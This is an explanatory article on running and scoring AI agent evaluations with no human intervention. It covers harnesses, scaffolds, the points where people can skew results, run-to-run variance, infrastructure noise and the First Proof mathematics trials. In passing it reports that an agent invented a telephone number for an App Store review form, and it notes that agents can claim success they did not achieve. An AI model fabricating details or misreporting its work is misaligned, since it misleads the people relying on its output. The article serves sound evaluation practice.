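# Fully automated evaluation of AI agents without human intervention: what it can and cannot establish

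## What does it mean to test an agent with no human intervention?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to complete a task. In a fully automated evaluation, software starts the agent on each task, nobody helps or corrects it while it works, and software decides whether it succeeded. AI companies, government institutes and university groups use such tests to compare models and track what agents can do. Automation makes it practical to run many attempts. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for about $40,000, or less than two dollars each.

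Testing an agent without human intervention means that people cannot step in once the agent has started. They still choose the tasks, write the instructions and decide what counts as success.

### A bug fix, step by step

A small example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* introduces the parts of such a test. The agent has to fix a security hole in a web application that lets visitors log in without a password.

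The harness is the software that starts the agent on each task, records what it does and collects its output. It copies the application's code into an isolated workspace and gives the agent its instructions. The model outputs a request to open the file that handles logins. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold opens the file and passes the contents back. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control code around the model. This exchange may go on for dozens of steps, as the model reads code, edits it, runs the program, reads the error and edits again. The run ends when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or spending.

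The next part is the grader, which determines whether the attempt succeeded. Here it consists of two tests, one that sends an empty password and one that sends no password at all, and the application must refuse both. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, also requires that the fix not break anything that worked before.

A run is one such attempt, from launch to final output. Its transcript is the full record, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. These two tests check only the repaired program, not the transcript, since an agent can report success without having achieved it. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says it has reserved a flight, where success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

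These terms vary between sources. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness", and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats harness and scaffold as the same thing. The distinction is worth keeping because the scaffold is part of what is being tested, while the harness should not affect the score. A result on the bug-fix task applies to one model in one scaffold, with one set of tools and one budget. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, warns against crediting such a result to the model alone.

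### Where people can change the result

A person can affect the outcome of the bug-fix test at eleven points, at least.

| When | What a person can do | In the bug-fix example |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Choose the tasks | Pick only bugs that come with clear tests |
| Before launch | Tune the prompt | Add an instruction to run the tests before finishing |
| Before launch | Make trial runs | See the agent run out of time on practice bugs, and raise the limit |
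| During the run | Give a hint | Name the file that holds the login code |
| During the run | Edit the prompt | Reword an instruction that the agent misread |
| During the run | Restart | Relaunch the agent after a crash |
| During the run | Supply credentials | Log in to a service on the agent's behalf |
| During the run | Allow extra time | Let the agent continue past its limit |
| After the run | Choose the best attempt | Submit the one working fix out of three |
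| After the run | Repair the format | Delete stray files from the fix |
| After the run | Correct the score | Overrule a test that rejects a valid fix |

Evaluators can make large choices before launch. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues picked their nine benchmarks from four fields of work and modified scaffolds that would otherwise have failed silently. Much of this work is called elicitation, the attempt to get an agent's best performance. If an evaluator adjusts the prompt on the same tasks used for the final score, the prompt comes to fit the quirks of those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a body of nine countries and the European Union, counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting the tasks three ways: two to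 five tasks for trying things out by hand, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, held back until the tuning is over.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recorded what they did when they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. They first made two dry runs and spent about eight working hours on the set-up. After the run began, they stepped in five times. Four of these interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability. Either Apple's policies required a person (its two-factor login dialogs, for example, block simulated clicks) or the agent's software crashed and needed a restart. The fifth was due to the agent, which lost track of credentials it already had, asked for help, and then found another way in.

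Some actions after the run can also change the score a great deal, though they look more innocent. If an agent fixes the bug in half of its attempts, the chance that at least one of three attempts works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. An evaluator who keeps the best of three and reports it as a single try would therefore report a success rate of about 88% instead of 50%. Corrections to the grading can matter as much. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved too much chance for anyone to reproduce the exact answer. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic gives only one figure for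 all the changes together, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from grading.

Those corrections were surely right, but the same freedom also helps an evaluator who wants a particular result. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, issued guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities that cover "spurious" failures, meaning easily fixed ones unrelated to ability. Evaluators may fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The guidelines also tell reviewers to treat a marked fall in the score after evaluators remove or redo runs as evidence of gaming. METR had in mind a developer with reasons to make its model look less capable than it is, whereas a company selling a model has reason to make it look more capable.

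### The rule

The protocol for an unattended run comes down to four instructions: fix the configuration, launch, touch nothing, score everything.

The configuration includes the model version, scaffold, prompts, tools, limits, tasks and grader, as well as the number of attempts and how they are combined. "Touch nothing" rules out interventions, meaning anything a person does after launch that could change a run's outcome or score. Software may still help. If the harness restarts a crashed agent because it was programmed in advance to do so, the restart is part of the configuration, but if an engineer notices the crash and restarts the agent, that is an intervention. "Score everything" means that crashed and embarrassing runs count too, and that if three attempts were planned, all three count towards the result as the plan specified.

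So the rule forbids what the table lists during and after the run, but does not restrict choices made before launch. An evaluator can pick easy bugs, spend a month working on the prompt and still truthfully report that no person intervened.

An evaluator can also get around the rule against human intervention by running the whole benchmark, reading the failures, improving the prompt and running the whole benchmark again. Each round follows the rule, but across rounds the evaluator is correcting the agent's work on the same tasks that produce the score. Only a set of unseen tasks, like the one NAAIMES recommends, prevents this.

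Evaluators can't always follow the last instruction, either. After paying for their runs, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues discovered from the transcripts that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark was affected by leaked test data. They dropped all of its results because they knew the numbers were worthless, and they disclosed this in print. Publicly withdrawing a whole configuration is at least different from quietly removing the runs that went badly.

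### Three things called "automated"

The word "automated" can refer to running the agent, grading its work or building the evaluation, and official documents do not always make clear which. NAAIMES defines an automated evaluation by its scoring alone, as one in which no person directly judges whether individual answers are correct. Under that definition, an evaluation would still be automated if an engineer gave the agent hints during the test, although the document is mainly about question-and-answer tests, which leave little opportunity for such help. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from the American standards agency NIST, applies a similar phrase to both language models and agents, and states that such evaluations cannot meet every objective.

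Humans still do most of the work of building tests, although *One-Eval* (2026) describes a system that turned 85 of 100 plain-language requests into correctly configured test plans with no manual correction. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes another system, whose output needed manual debugging about a third of the time.

An agent can run with or without human involvement, and either people or software can grade its work, which gives four kinds of test. Only an unattended run with automatic grading is a fully automated evaluation. SWE-bench Verified is normally used this way. The agent gets a bug report and works alone, and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded.

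In an unattended test with human grading, agents work without intervention and people judge the results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 fixes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR's staff had deleted leftover debugging files from the fixes by hand, a small format repair of the kind the strict rule forbids. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in mathematics, in which AI systems had 24 hours to work alone on ten research problems and about thirty expert referees judged the proofs.

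METR's 2024 guidelines allow a person to supervise a run that is graded automatically. If a spurious failure occurs during the run, an evaluator can clear it and let the agent continue, and the task's scoring program then grades the result as usual. METR offered this as an informed guess at good practice and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that way.

People attended the App Store test and assessed the agent's work. Apple's review process determined whether the app went on sale, and the researchers read the agent's logs to assess the rest. Apple approved the app, but its sound switch did nothing, and the agent had invented a telephone number for the review form.

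The same set of tasks can be used in more than one of these kinds of test. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of professional assignments, for human experts to grade. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that many of the results in circulation come from GDPval-AA, which is graded by a language model. Anyone who quotes a GDPval score needs to say which version it comes from.

### What the score is a score of

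An evaluator who tests an agent without human intervention still has to say what the score measures. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, trace the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. They reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered at least some evidence of construct validity.

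Repeatability, meaning that the same test gives the same score when run again, is a separate property. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers often cannot judge repeatability either. A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" would have rejected it on every run, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

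In the bug-fix example, automatic tests can also err in the other direction, by passing fixes that a project would reject. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges, METR mixed in the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. After METR adjusted for that baseline, the agents' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the automatic tests. METR cautions that this gap does not prove the agents could not have met the standard, because they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after review.

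Keeping people out of the run makes results more repeatable by removing one source of variation, the helper's judgement. Its effect on construct validity depends on which ability is being tested. A single hint invalidates a run as evidence that an agent can fix bugs unaided. But if the test is whether an agent can handle Apple's submission process, a run that ends at a login dialog software can't use is poor evidence either way, which is why Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues allow help with such obstacles. They ask evaluators to state which capability they are measuring and what claims a success would support. For SWE-bench Verified, an accurate statement would be that the agent can pass a project's tests at the first attempt, alone and without feedback. Writing fixes that a maintainer would accept is a different ability, and only about half of the test-passing fixes in METR's sample met that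 standard.

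## How is an unattended test run, and how well do its results repeat?

If nobody may step in during a run, evaluators have to decide in advance how to handle everything an engineer would otherwise deal with on the spot, and write those decisions into software. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues released from Princeton University in 2025, is a useful example, partly because the team published its transcripts and a long list of what went wrong. Before HAL, a researcher could take a week to connect a single benchmark to an agent, and several more weeks to run it one task at a time. HAL's harness cut both jobs to hours, which let a university-led group carry out 21,730 runs.

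### From one command to a score

In HAL, a single command starts the whole sequence, from preparing the machines to updating a public leaderboard. The evaluator first fixes the versions of the model, the scaffold and their software libraries. A scaffold needs only one function, "run", which takes a task and returns an answer. The same agent can therefore attempt both customer-service and coding tasks without anyone rewriting it.

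For each task, the harness creates a clean environment, copies in the task's files and the agent's code, and deletes the environment afterwards. The environment can be a container (a sealed-off space on a shared computer) or a separate virtual machine rented from a cloud company. Each task needs a clean environment because agents alter the machines they work on. If the agent in the bug-fix example installed a missing library and the next task ran on the same machine, the second result would depend on the first. Separate machines also let hundreds of tasks run at once, which accounts for most of the time HAL saves.

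An unattended run needs limits on time and spending, because an agent stuck in a loop will otherwise continue for as long as someone pays for it. HAL's harness enforces each benchmark's time limits and records the dollars spent and the number of tokens used (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

A retry rule has to separate the agent's failures from failures in the test infrastructure. Companies that host models limit how many requests a customer may send in a given period, and hundreds of parallel runs soon reach that limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents neither retried a refused request nor reported the refusal, so the harness recorded it as a wrong answer. Under a sensible rule, the harness would resend a refused request after a pause but never relaunch an agent because its answer was wrong. The evaluator needs to write the rule before seeing any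 results, because otherwise it becomes another way of picking the best attempt.

During the run, the harness records each call to the model, with its settings and cost. HAL's logs came to about 2.5 billion tokens and revealed leaked test data, which forced the team to withdraw one scaffold. When the agent finishes, the harness passes its output to the benchmark's grader and adds the result to the total.

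People still had plenty of repairs to make between runs. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an option that many scaffolds used, and those scaffolds stopped working. A widely used library identified reasoning models by matching the names of OpenAI's earlier ones, so GPT-5's reasoning setting did nothing until someone updated the library. A bug in the logging software took months to fix. These repairs don't break the rule against intervention if they happen before the runs that count, but they show that "one command" is enough to run the harness only when the software it depends on is working.

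### How far to trust one score

Suppose an agent passes 30 tasks out of 50, or 60%. If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 46% to 74%. This is a realistic case, because HAL used a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. With the full 500 tasks, the standard error would fall to about 2.2 points.

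The error has two sources. The evaluator may have happened to choose easy or hard tasks, and the agent may have been lucky or unlucky on the tasks it got. To separate them, let pᵢ be the agent's chance of passing task i. If the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, then

(standard error)² = [variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K] / n.

Repeating a test reduces only the uncertainty that comes from luck in individual runs. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, all the uncertainty comes from luck, and running each task ten times instead of once reduces the standard error from 6.9 points to 2.2. If the agent instead always passes 30 of the tasks and always fails the other 20, it will score exactly 60% every time, but the uncertainty about how it would do on other tasks of the same kind stays at about 6.9 points.

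*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Leaderboards usually report benchmark accuracy, even though buyers usually care about generalized accuracy.

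Real agents fall between the two imaginary cases. *AgentLens* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for coding agents, tested the model GLM-5.1 five times on the same 32 combinations of task and user type. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a scaffold for fixing bugs, shows the same pattern. Each of its six runs with GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but the agent solved 32.7% of them in at least one run.

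*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how well results repeat. The researchers tested three openly available models in two scaffolds at two settings each. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten full passes through the tasks differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

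The figures also allow a rough split between the two sources of error, luck and the choice of tasks. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from round to round. The formula for a single round of 500 tasks gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. The squares of the errors from the two sources add up to the square of the total, so luck accounts for about half of the uncertainty and the choice of tasks for the rest.

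Variation between rounds matters most when two agents have similar scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 15.7 × σ²/δ² rounds per agent, where σ is the standard deviation between rounds. At the median σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine rounds per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Many papers and product announcements report gains of two or three points from a single round.

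Thirty-six rounds of 500 tasks for two agents are 36,000 runs, which would cost about $66,000 at HAL's average of about $1.84 per run. That is more than HAL's entire budget. Costs also differ widely between benchmarks. One round cost about $13 on HAL's cheapest benchmark and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000. For most of the leaderboard, they could afford only one round, so they could not measure how much the scores vary. Small gaps between neighbouring scores therefore mean little.

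### At least once, or every time

If an agent passes a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) is pᵏ. With p = 0.6 and k = 5, pass@k is about 99% and pass^k is about 8%. A company could truthfully advertise the same agent with either number.

Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the attempt that worked, such as a test suite that any proposed fix must pass. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds on its own should use pass^k, because a second attempt does not undo a wrong refund.

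Both formulas hold for a single task, but putting a benchmark's average score into them gives badly wrong answers, as the DeepSWE agent's results show.

| Five tries per task | Formula applied to the 34.4% average | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| Success every time | 0.5% | 15.5% |

The average combines tasks the agent nearly always solves with tasks it almost never solves. The first group keeps the rate of unbroken success well above what the formula predicts, and extra tries rarely help on the second. Calculating both measures for each task and then averaging avoids this problem. Suppose an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task. A random group of k of those runs contains at least one success with probability 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and consists entirely of successes with probability C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things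 from a. For six successes in ten runs and k = 2, these probabilities are 87% and 33%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made consistency one part of a set of twelve measures modelled on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. For each task they calculated (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and then averaged the results across tasks. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes three times in five scores 0.04. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were.

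Models released over 24 months became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the same request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of approaching a task.

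That evidence covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and its newest models date from the first half of 2026, so it may understate how well current agents perform. Accuracy and consistency can also diverge only so far, because an agent that passes everything is perfectly consistent. The distinction therefore matters most for agents that still fail many of their tasks.

### Where the randomness comes from

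A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, identical input can produce different output. Computers round off when they add decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks.

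An agent then builds on whatever it has just written. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero on a SWE-bench Verified task, which was to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in one file and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

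Setting the temperature to zero delayed such splits but did not prevent them. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two scaffolds, runs typically first differed at the 56th token instead of the 5th. The scores were no steadier, and the agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to make results repeatable may therefore lower the agent's performance without making its scores more consistent.

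Longer tasks leave more room for early differences to grow. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the researchers reset the software to the same state before each run. Variation was greatest on tasks that involved several applications.

### What changes around the agent

Some variation has nothing to do with the agent, and an evaluator may not notice it. An evaluator who reaches a model over the internet can specify its name but cannot always control which version or copy runs. Together AI, which hosts models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version, R1 0528, on the day that version came out, without changing the name, so runs from before and after that day are not comparable, though they appear to be. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosts, could by default send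 one request to a copy of a model that stores its numbers in 4 bits and the next to a more precise 8-bit copy.

The same model can score differently depending on which service hosts it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, report that Microsoft's cloud service may refuse a prompt under its content policy when OpenAI's own service accepts the same prompt for the same model. The score doesn't distinguish such a refusal from an agent's inability to do the task.

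Machine resources have had the most careful study. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the memory specified for the task, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic then tested one Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and kept everything else the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points.

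With up to three times the specified resources, crashes became rarer but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard Python packages, which on a small machine uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. Raising the limit therefore changes what the test rewards, from economical use of resources to good use of heavy tools, both of which are reasonable things to test.

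The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the same pattern across its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it did not measure this formally. It advises doubting any lead of less than 3 points until the two set-ups are documented and matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

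Infrastructure can also determine which tasks are scored. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties with the rest. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. That range is wider than many gaps between models on a leaderboard.

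Live websites also change in ways that test settings cannot control. BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions, requires agents to search the open web. Other researchers who replaced the live web with a stored collection of pages found that many of the original questions had become unanswerable because sites had disappeared or changed. An agent that failed those questions in 2026 may have been no worse than one that passed them in 2025. Stored pages solve this problem, but they don't expose agents to the pop-ups, redesigns and outages of the real web. Zhu and colleagues prefer stored environments but accept that they make tests less realistic.

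### One scaffold for every model?

The scaffold is the largest of these influences that an evaluator chooses deliberately. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in one called Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much, for a difference of two points in accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of scaffolds, but the model changed too, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. In their comparisons that held the model constant, scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 cases on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, though the general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper.

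They also found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so the ranking of models depends on the scaffold. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% when both used Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. When each model used its own company's scaffold, Gemini scored 65.8% and Claude 68.9%. Claude's lead of about 3 points is uncertain, because each score has an error margin of nearly 3 points.

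Zhu and colleagues want to remove this source of variation by giving every model the same scaffold. They propose that evaluators adopt one open-source framework for prompts, planning, memory and tools, replace live services with stored copies, and agree on a single value of k for repeated attempts. The argument for this is that a benchmark meant to compare models should keep everything except the model the same. At present, benchmarks rarely do. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks it covers had results for four or more of HAL's models in the same scaffold.

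Zhu then built such a system with a larger team. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into a shared scaffold and tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. Scores changed a lot in both directions. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the original scaffold made it write its commands as plain text and often failed to interpret them. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11 and 36 points on three sets of customer-service tasks. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o had originally beaten GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the shared scaffold it lost by 28.7% to 55.7%.

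This reversal is evidence that rankings depend on the framework, as Zhu, Li and colleagues argue. But GPT-4o is the newer and generally more capable model, so the reversal also casts doubt on the shared scaffold. From the transcripts, they suggest that GPT-4o's wordier output delayed its tool calls or did not match the required format. If so, the scaffold happened to suit the other model's output better, and using it for both models did not make the comparison fair.

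The 2026 proposal acknowledges a related objection, that a common framework may favour the dominant way of building agents over unusual designs. It responds by keeping the framework open to extension and standardising only what evaluation needs. That is hard to reconcile with a proposal to standardise prompts, planning and memory, since those are where designs differ most.

A less ambitious approach is to share the harness and leave the scaffold free. HAL's harness accepts any scaffold that offers the "run" function, and Terminal-Bench (2025) uses Harbor, a harness that works with any agent that can be installed in a container. A shared harness puts machines, limits and logging under common control. Each result applies to a named pair of model and scaffold, and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard reports results that way. Someone choosing a product needs that result, but someone comparing models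 needs results from several scaffolds, including each company's own, and should distrust any ranking that holds in only one of them. There is no settled convention yet, and NIST describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### A flawed test can repeat perfectly

Tasks can still be faulty even when all of this is controlled. In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks, and agents then passed several that none had solved before. The largest gains came on tasks that had failed because of outdated software, unsuitable machine limits or faulty instructions. Snorkel AI reports that the score of one model and scaffold pair rose by 12.1 points, twice the largest effect that Anthropic found from machine resources. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark,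 SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

Errors of this kind, like the CORE-Bench grader's rejection of "96.12", do not show up as variation between runs. If an agent could solve all 100 tasks in a test but the graders for 30 of them rejected every correct solution, it would score 70% on every run. Broken tasks can even make a test look more dependable, because an impossible task produces the same result every time. In the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, a task the agent always fails counts as 1, the same as a task it always passes.

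After other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on 26 tasks that had passed a check. All the agents were clearly more accurate on the checked tasks, but their consistency was not reliably better. The faulty tasks had produced wrong results about as consistently as the sound tasks produced right ones.

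## Why keep people out of the run?

The main reason to keep people out of a run is to ensure that the score measures the agent's work alone. If someone helps, the score can mislead even when the tasks are sound and the machines are identical, because it reflects the work of both and does not show how much each contributed.

### How help can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A passes 50% of a set of tasks on its own and agent B passes 40%. Each developer then has an engineer step in when its agent fails. If an agent passes a share p of the tasks alone and its helper rescues a share r of the rest, the assisted score is

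p + (1 − p)r.

A's engineer has other work to do and rescues a tenth of the failures, which brings A to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 55%. B's engineer knows the tasks well and rescues two fifths, which brings B to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 64%. B leads by nine points, although A is the better agent. Rescuing anything over a quarter of B's failures would have been enough to put B ahead.

Nobody can infer an agent's unassisted pass rate from its assisted score alone. A score of 64% could come from an agent that passes 40% of the tasks by itself and has B's engineer to help, one that passes 60% and has a helper who fixes a tenth of its failures, or one that passes 10% and has an expert who fixes three fifths. Someone who plans to use the agent without help needs to know its unassisted pass rate.

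If both helpers rescued the same share of failures, the better agent would stay ahead, though by a smaller margin. But evaluators have no good way to make help equal. People differ in skill and get tired, and a developer's staff have a reason to try harder for their own product. Even the same engineer may rescue a larger share of one agent's failures than another's, because an agent that stops and asks a question is easier to rescue than one that confidently reports a wrong answer.

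### Gold medals under unknown conditions

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal result, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won an Olympiad gold medal himself, replied that what AI can do depends on how people test it. He thought a serious comparison with the students required a method stated in advance.

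Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* gives an example of why the method matters. AI systems often write several solutions to a problem and pick the strongest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best paper. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organisation could not validate the companies' methods. A blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), proposes that somebody outside the companies set and publish the conditions.

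The rule against human intervention would still let an agent pick among its own attempts, so Tao's point applies to more than human help. Two scores are comparable only if both sides worked under the same known conditions, and human help is the condition outsiders find hardest to check.

### First Proof begins on trust

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) is a project by research mathematicians who wanted to know how AI systems do at research mathematics "on their own, without an expert in the loop". In February 2026, they published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved each answer in roughly five pages or less but had not yet put the proofs online, so no system could look them up.

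Anyone could try the First Proof questions for about a week. The rules barred people from supplying mathematical ideas, but participants ran their own systems, and the organisers neither enforced the rules nor formally graded the answers. In preliminary tests, the organisers gave public models one try at each question and did not follow up, although they expected some back-and-forth to produce better answers. Only two of the proofs from those tests were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

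OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that its process was "not as clean as we would like" and describes what staff did. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training, so it became more capable during the week. OpenAI thought that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, but that figure reflects the work of a changing model and the people helping it.

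Google DeepMind's team took a much stricter approach. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that their agent Aletheia solved six problems with "absolutely no human intervention" in producing the solutions. They pasted in the questions unchanged and ran every answer through a checking prompt fixed beforehand. They did not ask the agent to explain steps they did not understand.

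But the six came from two versions of the agent. The team chose a preferred solution for each problem and acknowledges using its own expertise to do so. By the team's later assessment, one version had solved four problems and the other five, though the experts it consulted disagreed about one of those five. So human judgment affected the headline figure even though people stayed out of the runs. Feng and colleagues describe expert selection among attempts as "a potentially huge performance advantage".

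They also consider a harder case, in which a reviewer asks for clarification of one technical point and the system responds by making its proof rigorous. They think the result might still count as autonomous if the reviewer contributed no mathematics and everyone could read the exchange. But it takes an expert to know which step is weak, so even asking about that step gives the system useful information. With a rule against all intervention, evaluators don't have to judge how much a question helped.

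Together, the two companies seem to have solved about eight problems, at least partially, compared with three for everyone using public models. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests that the companies may have had better unreleased models, better scaffolds, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. The February results cannot show which of these explains the difference. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked Howlett, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

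### The organisers take over the runs

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June 2026. They started a fresh rented machine for each system, copied in the team's code and the ten new problems, and let the program run until it finished or 24 hours had passed. Each system had one attempt, with no further interaction. The organisers then collected the output and logs and shut the machine down.

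Thirty expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees graded each solution, which was labeled with an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that even the people running the tests knew the systems only by letters.

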